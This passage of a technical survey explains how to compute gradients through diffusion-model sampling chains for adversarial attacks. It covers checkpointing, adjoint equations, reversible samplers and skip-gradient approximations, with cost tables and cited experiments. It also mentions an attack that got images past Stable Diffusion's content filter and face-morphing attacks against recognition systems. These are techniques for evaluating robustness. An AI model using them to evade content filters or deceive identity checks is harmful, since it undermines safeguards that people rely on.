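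An attacker can checkpoint both steps and blocks by saving the state after each denoising step and, while recomputing a step, saving only the arrays passed between its blocks. Each network call then runs forward three times, first to produce the image, then to recover the arrays between blocks, and finally, one block at a time, to recover the activations inside each block. Saving the arrays between blocks during the first pass would avoid the second, but they are much larger than latents. One full-resolution array with 320 channels takes about 5 MB in 32-bit numbers, so saving ten from each of 100 network calls would take about 5 GB.

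At the other extreme are schedules that save fewer states than there are steps and run parts of the chain again from the nearest saved one. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe a recursive version that splits the chain in half, then splits each half, and so on. Its memory grows only with $\log_2 n$, but the total number of forward steps grows with $n\log_2 n$. Binomial schedules, from the older literature on automatic differentiation, choose the positions of the saved states optimally. With room for $c$ states at a time, and at most $r$ runs of any step before the run that records its activations, they can handle a chain of up to

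$$\binom{c+r}{c}=\frac{(c+r)!}{c!\,r!}$$

steps. Five saved states and three runs are enough for 56 steps, so a 50-step chain fits. Such schedules were made for simulations whose individual states are enormous. For an image latent of 64 KB, they save about 3 MB and add more than a third to the computing time of ordinary checkpointing.

The table compares the options for the same example of 50 guided steps with 4 GB of activations per step. Compute is measured in network calls, and one backward pass counts as two calls.

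| Schedule | Chain activations in memory | Compute per gradient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Store everything | 200 GB | 300 |
| Segments of seven steps | 28 GB | 400 |
| One checkpoint per step | 4 GB | 400 |
| One per step, plus blocks | Under 4 GB | 500 |
| Binomial, five saved states | 4 GB | About 540 |

### Why "twice the computation" means a third more

Published overheads for checkpointing range from almost nothing to a factor of two, largely because authors count different things. By the usual count, plain backpropagation takes $3N$ network calls. Checkpointing adds $N$ forward calls, which doubles the number of forward calls but increases the total work by one third, to $4N$.

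Novack and colleagues give their overhead as twice the number of model calls. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, put theirs at "roughly 2× more computation". Their attack adds faint noise to a recording so that a diffusion model meant to clean up the speech produces different words. It uses 25 denoising steps and 150 attack iterations, so the standard count gives 11,250 network calls without checkpointing and 15,000 with it. By that count, checkpointing doubles only the forward calls and increases the total by a third.

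For a backward pass that costs $b$ forward calls, the ratio of checkpointed to plain computation is

$$\frac{2+b}{1+b}$$

The slowdown factor is 1.33 for $b=2$ and 1.5 for $b=1$, and would reach 2 only if backward passes required no computation. Attacks that skip the weight gradients have a $b$ closer to 1 than training does, so a realistic overhead for an attack is between 33% and 50%.

Measurements from ordinary training are close to the lower figure. Chen, Xu and colleagues cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB, and their 2016 abstract reports 30% more running time. Packt Hub, a technology site, reported 20% for a later software package by Tim Salimans and Yaroslav Bulatov. The overhead can be below one third because the software doesn't have to recompute everything. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the results of slow convolutions and dropping those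 of normalization and activation functions, which are quick to recompute.

With per-step checkpointing, the earlier formula for the cost of attacking one image becomes

$$\text{compute}\;\approx\;4\,g\,N\,K\,M\quad\text{network calls}$$

With checkpointing, the guided attack with 50 steps and 30 iterations needs 12,000 calls instead of 9,000. The attack on a 50-step purification defence, with 20 iterations and 20 EOT runs, needs 80,000 instead of 60,000.

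### From training to attacks

Chen, Xu and colleagues applied their method to recurrent networks on long sequences, which, like a sampling chain, run one network many times in succession. In 2022, Watson and colleagues used checkpointing to learn the settings of samplers with 5 to 25 steps. They kept every partly denoised image in memory and recomputed the calls to the network, which in their software required only a wrapper around the network function. They computed gradients for the sampler's settings rather than the starting noise, but the backward pass through the chain is the same.

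Attacks on purification defences began using gradient checkpointing in 2023. Kang and colleagues say they were the first to use memory-efficient backpropagation against these defences. However, *ADBM* (2024) credits another 2023 paper with using checkpointing to compute DiffPure's full gradient, so it isn't clear who was first. *ADBM* also criticizes that paper's attack for using too few iterations or EOT samples. Even when there is enough memory to compute an exact gradient, computing thousands of them can still take too long.

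*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines checkpointing with PGD and EOT to differentiate the whole defence. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses the same combination in its evaluation method, and notes that generating the attacks still takes a lot of computation even when memory is no longer a problem.

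### A test from 5 to 1,000 steps

Kang and colleagues measured how much memory their segment-wise algorithm saves when processing 16 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, at a time on one Nvidia RTX A6000 with about 49 GB of memory. They compared it with plain backpropagation, which stores the whole graph, as used in a 2022 defence paper by Blau and colleagues. That paper had considered only short chains, such as 14 steps on CIFAR-10.

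| Steps | Stored graph: memory | Stored graph: time | Segment-wise: memory | Segment-wise: time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 14.5 GB | 0.45 s | 2.8 GB | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 23.7 GB | 0.83 s | 2.7 GB | 0.85 s |
| 15 | 32.9 GB | 1.25 s | 2.8 GB | 1.26 s |
| 20 | 38.8 GB | 1.80 s | 2.8 GB | 1.82 s |
| 30 | Did not fit | – | 2.9 GB | 2.67 s |
| 1,000 | Did not fit | – | 3.9 GB | 85.81 s |

The stored graph grew by about 1.6 GB per step on average. At that rate, 30 steps would need around 55 GB, more than the card has, and 1,000 steps would need about 1.6 TB. Segment-wise memory rose by only 1.2 GB between 5 and 1,000 steps. The algorithm saves one batch of images for every noising step and another for every denoising step, and these account for nearly 400 MB of that increase. Kang and colleagues don't break down the rest.

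The times are harder to explain, because checkpointing should have taken about a third longer, but the two methods were within about 2% of each other at every length where both ran. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a backward pass taking much longer than a forward one, which would reduce the overhead but not remove it. The timing may have left out the initial run that saves the states, since their pseudocode takes those states as inputs. The segment-wise time would then cover one forward run and one backward run, as in plain backpropagation. If so, the similar times don't show that checkpointing adds no time, but the memory results are unaffected.

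Even if the reported times are accurate, long chains are still slow to attack. Kang and colleagues' standard attack uses 100 iterations with 20 EOT runs each, which requires 2,000 gradients. Against a 1,000-step defence, each gradient takes 85.81 seconds, so attacking 16 images takes about 48 hours.

### What the second run must reproduce

The gradient is exact only if the second run of each step repeats the first, so the saved states must keep their full precision. Rounding them to 16 bits would save negligible memory, and the software would compute each Jacobian at a slightly different point from the one in the first run.

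Each step also has inputs besides the state, such as its time value, its position in the noise schedule, the prompt and the guidance weight. A step that receives the wrong time value still runs and returns a plausible gradient, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Because ACA tunes a separate embedding of the empty prompt for every step, the backward run would have to use the embedding that belongs to the step it is rebuilding. Some faster samplers reuse the network's predictions from earlier steps, so the attacker has to save those predictions as part of the state and pass a gradient back to each.

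Random noise matters less than one might expect if there is a checkpoint at every step. Many stochastic samplers compute

$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t,t)+\sigma_t\,z$$

where $\mu$ contains the network call, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ is a fixed number. The noise doesn't appear in the derivative with respect to $x_t$. It does affect the next state, but the attacker has already saved that state from the original run. A second run with different noise would therefore still give the right Jacobian.

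This no longer holds when a segment contains several steps, because new noise in one step changes the input to the next. It also fails when the network predicts the size of the noise, because $\sigma_t$ then depends on $x_t$ and the derivative includes $z$. In these cases the software must save the noise or restore the random number generator's earlier state before recomputing the segment.

In some experiments, Makarov and colleagues went further and froze one noise path for the entire optimization, which made the system deterministic and the gradients more stable. Checkpointing only requires the noise to match between the two runs that produce a single gradient. The next gradient can use new noise, as EOT requires.

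Random layers inside the network can also make the two runs differ. Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, would zero different ones in the second run. An attacker normally switches it off, as the defender does when using the model. Both runs must also use the same number format, because 16-bit activations would not match 32-bit ones. Even then, small differences can remain because graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order.

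DiffBreak, a later study of attacks on purification, found mistakes of this sort in existing implementations of the gradient. To check for them, an attacker can shorten the chain to two or three steps, if plain backpropagation fits in memory at that length, and compute the gradient with and without checkpointing, using the same noise. The two results should agree up to rounding. For a long chain, the attacker can instead move the starting noise slightly in a random direction, rerun the sampler with all other noise unchanged, and compare the change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient.

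## Adjoint equations and reversible samplers

Checkpointing saves the state after every denoising step. An attacker can avoid storing these states by running the sampler in reverse during the backward pass, recovering each state from the one that followed it. The adjoint method does this approximately by solving a differential equation, while reversible samplers use a step formula that has an exact inverse.

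### Sampling as a differential equation

DDIM's resemblance to Euler's method becomes exact after a change of variables. Divide the state by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and measure the noise relative to the remaining signal:

$$u_t=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad r_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad u_{t-1}=u_t+(r_{t-1}-r_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The last formula is the DDIM step in the new variables and also one Euler step for the equation $du/dr=\epsilon_\theta$. During sampling, $r$ falls from about 15 at Stable Diffusion's noisiest state to 0 at the finished image. A sampler with more steps follows the solution more closely.

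The adjoint method works for any equation of this kind, so we can write the sampler more simply as $dx/dt=v(x,t)$, where $v$ contains the network. Sampling starts from the noise $x(T)$ and integrates the equation back to $t=0$ to produce the image $x(0)$.

Define the adjoint $g(t)$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time $t$. It is the continuous counterpart of the vector $g_t$ in ordinary backpropagation. Over a short time $h$, the sampler moves from $x(t)$ to approximately $x(t)-h\,v(x(t),t)$. The Jacobian of that move is $I-h\,\partial v/\partial x$, and the chain rule gives

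$$g(t)\;\approx\;\Big(I-h\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}g(t-h)$$

Subtracting $g(t-h)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero produces the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}g,\qquad\quad g(0)=\nabla_{x(0)}L$$

The attacker gets $g(0)$ from the classifier and solves the equation from $t=0$ to $t=T$. The final value, $g(T)$, is the gradient with respect to the starting noise.

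### The backward solve

The matrix $\partial v/\partial x$ depends on the state, so the solver needs $x(t)$ at every step back to the noise. The basic version stores only the finished image and recovers the earlier states by integrating the sampler's own equation back towards noise, together with the adjoint equation. At each step, one network call at the current state gives the direction for $x$, and a backward pass through that call gives the vector-Jacobian product for $g$. The solver then updates both and discards the activations. At the end it has the gradient and an estimate of the starting noise, which the attacker already knew.

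The memory needed is therefore one network call's activations and a few arrays the size of the image or latent. Compared with checkpointing, this saves only the stored states, about 3 MB in the earlier example of 50 guided steps. Compute is the same as with checkpointing when a solver that makes one network call per step uses $N$ steps in both directions. The forward run takes $N$ calls and each backward step takes the equivalent of three, for a total of $4N$. The main practical advantage is that the backward solve can use a different number of steps from the sampler, or a different solver.

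*AdjointDPM* (Pan, Liew and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Stable Diffusion and smaller models. It changed variables much as above, then solved both directions with a general-purpose software package. Without the change, a numerical solver would have to approximate a term proportional to $x$ in the usual form of the diffusion equation. The new form lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 from 9.50 to 4.36 with ten network calls per image, and from 5.64 to 2.58 with 50. These figures measure image quality, and the gradients may not have improved by the same amount.

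*AdjointDEIS* (Blasingame and Liu, 2024) introduces solvers specifically for the adjoint equation of a diffusion model. They also handle the proportional term exactly. The second-order version reuses the vector-Jacobian product from the previous step, so it gains accuracy without extra network calls.

### Samplers that add noise

A stochastic sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a random increment at every moment:

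$$dx=v(x,t)\,dt+s(t)\,dw$$

Here $dw$ is the increment of a random path and $s(t)$ scales it. In general, the adjoint equation has a random term containing the derivative of $s$ with respect to $x$. In a diffusion model $s$ depends only on time, so this derivative is zero. Blasingame and Liu proved that the adjoint then follows the same kind of ordinary differential equation as before. Checkpointing relies on the discrete version of this result.

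In the usual diffusion SDE, the network's contribution to $v$ is twice as large as in the deterministic equation. The same solver therefore works for both if the network's derivative is multiplied by 2 for the SDE.

The gradient still varies from run to run because the random path determines the states at which the solver computes the derivatives. Recovering those states also requires the same random path. Blasingame and Liu recorded the states during sampling and calculated the noise added between each consecutive pair. Storing the states, however, removes the method's small advantage over checkpointing. Nie and colleagues had earlier used an adjoint equation for an SDE, solved with a general-purpose solver, in their tests of DiffPure.

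### Two adversarial experiments

Pan, Liew and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier by optimizing the starting noise of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They kept images that the classifier labelled correctly, chose a wrong class for each, and used the adjoint gradient to push the classifier's prediction towards that class. Each entry of the noise could change by at most 0.8, which is a loose limit because the entries are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

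They report a success rate of 51.2% on 830 images in ten classes, counting any wrong label as a success, not only the chosen one. Rates for the five classes listed separately ranged from 45.3% to 75.8%. Because the attackers controlled the sampler, errors in the gradient can't have inflated these rates. But they report no second attack with a different gradient and the same noise limit, so we can't tell how many failures a better gradient would have avoided.

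The same paper describes an attack on Stable Diffusion's content filter, with a limit of 0.9 on the noise. It shows examples of images that got past the filter but doesn't report a success rate.

Blasingame and Liu tested their solver on face morphing, an attack that blends two people's photographs into one image that a face-recognition system accepts as either person. They first inverted both photographs and blended the resulting noise. Then they optimized the blend, along with the network's conditioning input, to bring the finished face close to both people according to one recognition model. Each of the 50 optimization steps used a 20-step DDIM chain and, in the main test, 20 steps for the adjoint. They evaluated the attack on 489 pairs of faces against three other recognition models, so it is a transfer attack.

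The table gives the percentage of morphs that each model accepted as both people, with the acceptance threshold set so that 0.1% of comparisons between different people would pass. The first two rows show earlier diffusion methods that use no gradients. DiM blends the two faces, and Morph-PIPE makes 21 blends and picks the best.

| Method | Adjoint steps | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
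| DiM | – | 92.2 | 90.2 | 93.1 |
| Morph-PIPE | – | 95.9 | 92.8 | 95.5 |
| Adjoint, deterministic sampler | 20 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Adjoint, stochastic sampler | 20 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Adjoint, deterministic sampler | 15 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Adjoint, deterministic sampler | 10 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Adjoint, deterministic sampler | 5 | 69.9 | 60.7 | 64.2 |

The attack beat both earlier methods on all three models with 20 adjoint steps, but with five it did far worse than plain blending, so following the gradient was harmful. Using ten steps instead of 20 would reduce the network calls per gradient from about 80 to 50, but most of the improvement disappeared. Some of that loss may have occurred because the states were saved at 20 points, which don't line up with ten or 15 backward steps.

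The learning rate also mattered a lot. The main text gives it as 0.01, but the appendix lists the best results under 0.1 and much lower ones under 0.01 (95.5%, 92.6% and 95.9%), about the same as Morph-PIPE's. At a learning rate of 1, the attack with 20 adjoint steps still scored about 99% on all three models, while the attack with five scored below 3%. An inaccurate gradient lowers the success rate more when the attacker takes large steps.

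Blasingame and Liu count 2,250 network calls for the attack. Inverting the photographs takes 250, and the other 2,000 come from 50 iterations of 20 sampling steps and 20 adjoint steps each. The total is 4,250 if backward passes are also counted.

### Two errors in ten Euler steps

An adjoint gradient can be wrong for two separate reasons, and a small example shows both. Over one unit of time, the exact solution of $dx/dt=-3x$ shrinks from $x=1$ to $e^{-3}\approx0.050$. Euler's method with ten steps of 0.1 multiplies $x$ by $1-0.3=0.7$ at each step and ends at $0.7^{10}\approx0.028$.

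When Euler's method is run in reverse from the end, each backward step uses the slope at the state it starts from, $-3x$, and subtracts the corresponding move, which multiplies $x$ by 1.3. A forward step followed by a backward one therefore multiplies $x$ by $0.7\times1.3=0.91$ rather than 1. After ten steps in each direction, $x$ returns to only $0.91^{10}\approx0.39$ of its starting value. DDIM inversion is inexact for the same reason.

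In this example the derivative of the slope is $-3$ everywhere, so the wrong states would not affect the gradient. With a neural network, the derivative depends on the state, so a solver that has drifted from the forward path computes it for a different image. Errors also tend to grow when the solver runs in reverse. Following $dx/dt=-3x$ exactly in reverse multiplies both $x$ and any small error in it by $e^3\approx20$.

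The second error remains even if the solver retraces the path perfectly. The derivative of the end value with respect to the starting value is 0.050 for the continuous equation and 0.028 for the ten Euler steps. An attacker who makes images with ten Euler steps needs the second number. An accurate adjoint solver returns the first, so improving the solver takes the result further from the gradient that the attack requires. (Solving the adjoint equation with ten Euler steps gives exactly 0.028 here, but only because the slope's derivative is constant.)

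PGD would be unaffected if every direction were off by the same factor, but the factor can differ between directions. For example, a second direction that follows $dx/dt=-x$ shrinks more slowly, and its derivative is 0.349 with ten Euler steps and 0.368 in the continuous equation. This is 12.3 times the first direction's derivative for the sampler and 7.4 times for the continuous equation. The gradient at a pixel usually combines positive and negative contributions from many such directions, so changing their relative weights can change its sign.

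Both errors shrink with smaller steps. With 100 Euler steps, the reverse run recovers 91% of the starting value, and the discrete derivative is 0.048. But attackers generally use short chains to save compute, where the errors are largest.

Storing the states removes the first error. Blasingame and Liu compared storing the states with recomputing them, using 20 steps. Recomputing gave 94.3%, 89.8% and 93.9% on the three recognition models, and storing gave 95.5%, 92.6% and 95.9%. The gain is small but consistent across the models, at 6, 14 and 10 of the 489 morphs. They also stored the states in their main test.

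The second error remains. It is visible when their first-order formula is written with the coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ of the DDIM step, next to the exact recursion:

$$\text{exact:}\quad g_t=a_t\,g_{t-1}+b_t\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

$$\text{adjoint:}\quad g_t=a_t\,g_{t-1}+a_t\,b_t\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1)}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

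The adjoint formula differentiates the network at the cleaner end of the step, while the sampler called it at the noisier end. The formula also has an extra factor $a_t$, which makes the network's term 20% too large in the earlier example with $a_t=1.2$. Both differences vanish as the steps get smaller. But an attacker who has stored the states can use per-step checkpointing, which applies the exact formula with the same number of network calls.

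### EDICT and DOODL

Reversible samplers remove the first error without storing states. EDICT, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image editing, denoises two copies of the image together. Each copy's update uses the network's prediction for the other. In the form that Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026), in *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, give it, one step from the pair $(x_t,\tilde x_t)$ is

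$$\begin{aligned}
x^{*}&=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)\\
\tilde x^{*}&=a_t\,\tilde x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x^{*},t)\\
x_{t-1}&=p\,x^{*}+(1-p)\,\tilde x^{*}\\
\tilde x_{t-1}&=p\,\tilde x^{*}+(1-p)\,x_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are ordinary DDIM updates with the predictions swapped. The last two mix the copies, with a weight $p$ between 0 and 1, to stop them drifting apart.

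To undo the step, work from the bottom up. The last line contains only one unknown, $\tilde x^{*}$, and the third then gives $x^{*}$. With $x^{*}$ available, the sampler can repeat the network call in the second line and solve for $\tilde x_t$:

$$\tilde x_t=\frac{\tilde x^{*}-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x^{*},t)}{a_t}$$

The first line gives $x_t$ in the same way. Unlike in DDIM inversion, the correct input to each network call is always available already.

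DOODL, published the same year by a largely overlapping group, uses EDICT to compute gradients with respect to the starting noise. It starts from the finished pair, inverts one step to recover the previous pair, passes the gradient back through that step, and repeats until it reaches the noise. This works like checkpointing, except that it reconstructs the states instead of saving them. Apart from rounding, it gives the exact gradient of the EDICT chain, so it avoids both of the adjoint method's errors.

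Each EDICT step makes two network calls where DDIM makes one. Even if the software reuses the calls from the inversion for the backward pass, a gradient takes the equivalent of $8N$ calls, twice as many as checkpointed DDIM. For 50 guided steps, that is 800 calls instead of 400. Novack and colleagues, who chose checkpointing for their music generator, also report that the approach doubles the computation and describe it as unstable.

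Part of the instability comes from the mixing. In the forward direction, the two mixing lines shrink any difference between the copies by a factor of $p^2$, so inverting them enlarges it by $1/p^2$. Over 50 steps with $p=0.9$, ignoring the network, the difference grows about 38,000-fold. A rounding error of $10^{-7}$, typical of 32-bit numbers, grows to about 0.004. In 16-bit numbers, the rounding errors would swamp the image. *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) adds that even processing images in different batches can introduce small discrepancies that grow during inversion.

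Pan, Liew and colleagues measured the memory use of the two approaches on Stable Diffusion, using a 32 GB card. Computing one gradient with respect to the starting noise took 19.63 GB with AdjointDPM and 23.24 GB with DOODL. They attribute the difference to EDICT's paired process. A second latent takes only 64 KB, so most of the extra 3.6 GB must come from something else, perhaps the activations of the second network call in each step.

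They also used both methods to steer Stable Diffusion towards particular dog breeds, giving each method 31 sampling steps and 30 rounds of optimization. AdjointDPM reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance by 7.1%, and DOODL reduced it by 5.3%. The two methods use different samplers, so the result doesn't show which gradient was more accurate.

### Newer reversible solvers

Later designs avoid the second network call by computing each state from the previous two. O-BELM (2024) is one of them, and *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) uses it to invert photographs. Its step has the form

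$$x_{t-1}=A_t\,x_{t+1}+B_t\,x_t+C_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

where the three coefficients come from the noise schedule. The network sees only the middle state, so one can solve the same equation for $x_{t+1}$ and run the chain backwards. A gradient through this chain would need about $4N$ calls, as with checkpointed DDIM.

A sampler can be exactly invertible and still be inaccurate in the forward direction. When the steps are equal in $r$, O-BELM becomes the leapfrog rule, which computes each new state from the state before last and the slope at the last state. For $dx/dt=-3x$ with steps of 0.1, each new value is the one before last minus 0.6 times the last. If the sequence starts at 1 and an ordinary Euler step takes it to 0.7, the next values are 0.58, 0.35, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.29, and later values alternate between negative and positive. The tenth step gives 0.46, nine times the correct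 0.050. Running the rule in reverse from there still recovers the starting value exactly.

Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Rex*, built a family of reversible solvers intended to be more stable. These again carry two states, and a setting $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the forward run pulls them together. They tested inversion on 100 photographs with Stable Diffusion, without extra guidance, using 10, 20 and 50 steps. Their solver had the smallest reconstruction error at every step count, while O-BELM's error grew with the number of steps. In an editing test, EDICT returned almost the original picture whatever the instruction, and BDIA, another solver that uses the two previous states, failed badly.

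With Euler's method as the base, the solver is stable on the $-3x$ example only if $\zeta$ is below 0.7. But the inverse divides by $\zeta$ at every step, so a low $\zeta$ magnifies rounding errors. Blasingame and Liu set $\zeta$ to 0.999 for images and 0.001 for a molecular simulation. Like EDICT, the solver evaluates its base method twice per step, but it extends to stochastic samplers and can regenerate the random path from a single seed instead of storing it.

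Barancikova and colleagues gave up exact inversion to gain stability. Their solvers return to the starting state with a small error that shrinks rapidly as the steps get smaller. They found that most exactly reversible solvers lost quality sharply when an edit changed much of the picture, and that their own lost the least among the reversible and near-reversible methods they compared. An attacker who used such a solver for gradients would reintroduce a little of the first error, though much less than with DDIM.

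An attacker who controls the sampling chain can choose any of these solvers, but in a purification defence the defender has already chosen the sampler. If the attacker substitutes an EDICT or Rex chain, its exact gradient is that of a different computation from the one that cleans the image. Checkpointing, by contrast, works with the defender's own steps.

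## Skip gradients and one-step gradients

Checkpointing, adjoint solvers and reversible samplers all send the gradient backwards through the network at every denoising step. Methods that use less compute skip some or all of these backward passes, so the vector they return is not the exact gradient. An identity backward pass skips the whole sampling chain and returns the gradient unchanged. ACA's skip gradient only multiplies it by a constant, while Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO) also includes the network's derivative at a single step. All three still run the full chain forwards, so the classifier always receives the sampler's actual output.

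### The identity backward pass

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that contain operations without a useful derivative. Rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth is a simple example. The output stays flat as the input changes and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives the attacker nothing to follow. BPDA runs the rounding as usual in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the operation changes its input only slightly, the simplest choice is the identity function. For a defence $P$ that processes the image before the classifier, this gives

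$$\nabla_x L\big(P(x)\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=P(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient unchanged to the original pixels.

The substitution must apply only to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also applied it to the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. They also found that BPDA often needs more iterations because each step is slightly wrong.

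Diffusion purification is differentiable, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA to get a derivative. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses BPDA because the full gradient takes too much time and memory. Athalye and colleagues mention in a footnote that BPDA can also help with differentiable networks, by providing a more useful gradient than the true one. However, for defences that run a network repeatedly and so make gradients explode or vanish, they recommend a change of variables. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the defence $P$ leaves unchanged, so $P(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker then only has to differentiate $h$ and the classifier.

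### ACA's substitution

In ACA, Chen and colleagues derive the skip gradient by solving the noising equation for the clean image:

$$x_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,x_t-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_t}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

At Stable Diffusion's noisiest state this is about 14.58, so they replace the derivative of the whole chain with that constant:

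$$\nabla_{x_N}L\;\approx\;\rho\,\nabla_{x_0}L,\qquad \rho\approx14.58$$

Holding $\epsilon$ fixed is the weak point of this derivative. It is reasonable in training, where the image and the noise are independent. During sampling, however, the network predicts the noise from the current state, so a change to $x_N$ also changes the predicted noise at every step.

The skip gradient is the exact formula with the network's derivative removed from all $N$ DDIM Jacobians, $J_t=a_tI+b_t\,\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$. Only the numbers $a_t$ remain, and their product, $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}$, is ACA's constant.

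The constant's value doesn't affect ACA, because each iteration divides the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which cancels $\rho$. ACA then adds momentum and moves every entry of $x_N$ by 0.04 in the direction given by the sign of the accumulated gradient. These updates are the same as those of BPDA with an identity backward pass. However, the identity is justified in BPDA because a purified image resembles its input, and this doesn't hold for ACA, where $x_N$ is noise and $x_0$ is a photograph.

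A Gaussian model offers a better argument for the skip gradient. Suppose that images vary along each of several perpendicular directions with its own standard deviation $s_i$, and that the sampler takes many small steps. The starting noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the chain has to multiply it by about $s_i$ in direction $i$. If $c_i$ is the classifier's gradient in that direction, the exact gradient with respect to the noise is about $s_ic_i$. Moving the noise by a small amount $\eta$ along the skip gradient then changes the loss by about

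$$\eta\sum_i (s_i c_i)\,c_i=\eta\sum_i s_i c_i^2$$

which is never negative. In this model, the skip gradient always points uphill, although not in the steepest direction. It puts as much effort into directions that the chain nearly erases as into those that determine the picture. Real images aren't Gaussian and the Jacobians of a real network can mix directions, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

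Chen and colleagues' ablation covers momentum and a function that brings out-of-range pixel values back into range, but they did not compare the skip gradient with any other gradient. With 50 denoising steps and ten attack iterations, 87.7% to 93.1% of the images fooled the classifier used to build them, depending on which of four it was. The exact gradient might have succeeded on some of the rest. Ten skip gradients through the guided chain take 1,000 network calls, and ten exact gradients with checkpointing would take 4,000, so the comparison is feasible.

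*SCA* (2024), a later diffusion attack that also uses momentum and a limit on the perturbation, estimates its gradients from random directions instead.

### A constant gradient over two or three steps

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) provides the closest thing to an ablation, though for a different attack, Diff-PGD. In each iteration, Diff-PGD adds noise to the current image, removes it with a few denoising steps and runs the classifier on the result. It then updates the current image with PGD. The original version differentiates through the denoising steps, while an accelerated version replaces their derivative with a constant. The table compares the two versions' resource use on one RTX A6000 with ten attack iterations.

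| Denoising steps | Chain derivative | Memory | Time per image |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | Computed | About 18 GB | 8 s |
| 2 | Constant | About 4 GB | 4 s |
| 3 | Computed | About 20 GB | 10 s |
| 3 | Constant | About 4 GB | 5 s |

Using the constant halved the running time. For two steps, the number of network calls falls by more than half, from 62 to 22, if both versions run the chain once more at the end. The time saving may be smaller because the classifier and other fixed work take the same time in both versions.

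The accelerated attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images when each pixel could change by up to 16/255, and on 98.8% with a limit of 8/255. With 15 iterations, it succeeded on every image at both limits. The constant gradient was good enough for this attack, but with success rates this high, a better gradient could hardly show an advantage. The paper gives no matching success rates for the original version on ResNet-50, only a plot showing high success after more than five iterations.

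Diff-PGD is an easy case for the approximation because it starts two or three steps from the end of a 50-step sampler, so the cleaned image closely resembles its input. ACA starts from almost pure noise and applies the approximation across all 50 steps, so Diff-PGD's success rates are weak evidence of how well a constant approximates the gradient there.

### Keeping one network derivative

Dou and colleagues introduced SDO in 2025 for optimizing either the starting noise or the weights of a diffusion model. When the variable is $x_N$, SDO tracks gradients through the first network call of the sampling chain and switches tracking off for all the others. The arithmetic that combines each prediction with the current state stays tracked throughout:

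```
x = x[N]
for t = N, N-1, ..., 1:
    if t == N:
        e = network(x, t)              # tracked
    else:
        e = network(x, t), no graph    # treated as a constant
    x = a[t] * x + b[t] * e            # always tracked
loss(x).backward()
```

The last line of the loop connects the loss directly to the starting noise, so switching off gradient tracking there too would make the gradient with respect to $x_N$ zero.

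In the DDIM steps shown here, every Jacobian except $J_N$ shrinks to $a_tI$. SDO therefore returns

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{N-1}}}\;J_N^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_0}L$$

and switching off tracking for the one remaining network call gives ACA's skip gradient exactly. The next table orders the methods by what they keep. Costs are in network calls for an unguided chain.

| Method | What the backward pass keeps | Compute per gradient |
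|---|---|---:|
| Exact, with checkpointing | All $N$ network derivatives | $4N$ |
| SDO | One network derivative and a scale factor | $N+2$ |
| ACA's skip gradient | A scale factor | $N$ |
| BPDA with the identity | Nothing | $N$ |

For 50 steps, SDO takes 52 calls and checkpointing takes 200. Most of SDO's calls are in the forward run, so removing its last backward pass would reduce its total by less than 4%.

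### Where the formula comes from

Dou and colleagues derive SDO from Picard iteration, a way to compute all the states of a sampling chain in parallel. It is easiest to follow in the variables that turn DDIM into Euler's method, where each step simply adds something to the state. With $h_t$ for the addition made at step $t$, the step is $u_{t-1}=u_t+h_t(u_t)$. Adding up the steps from the start gives every state as a sum:

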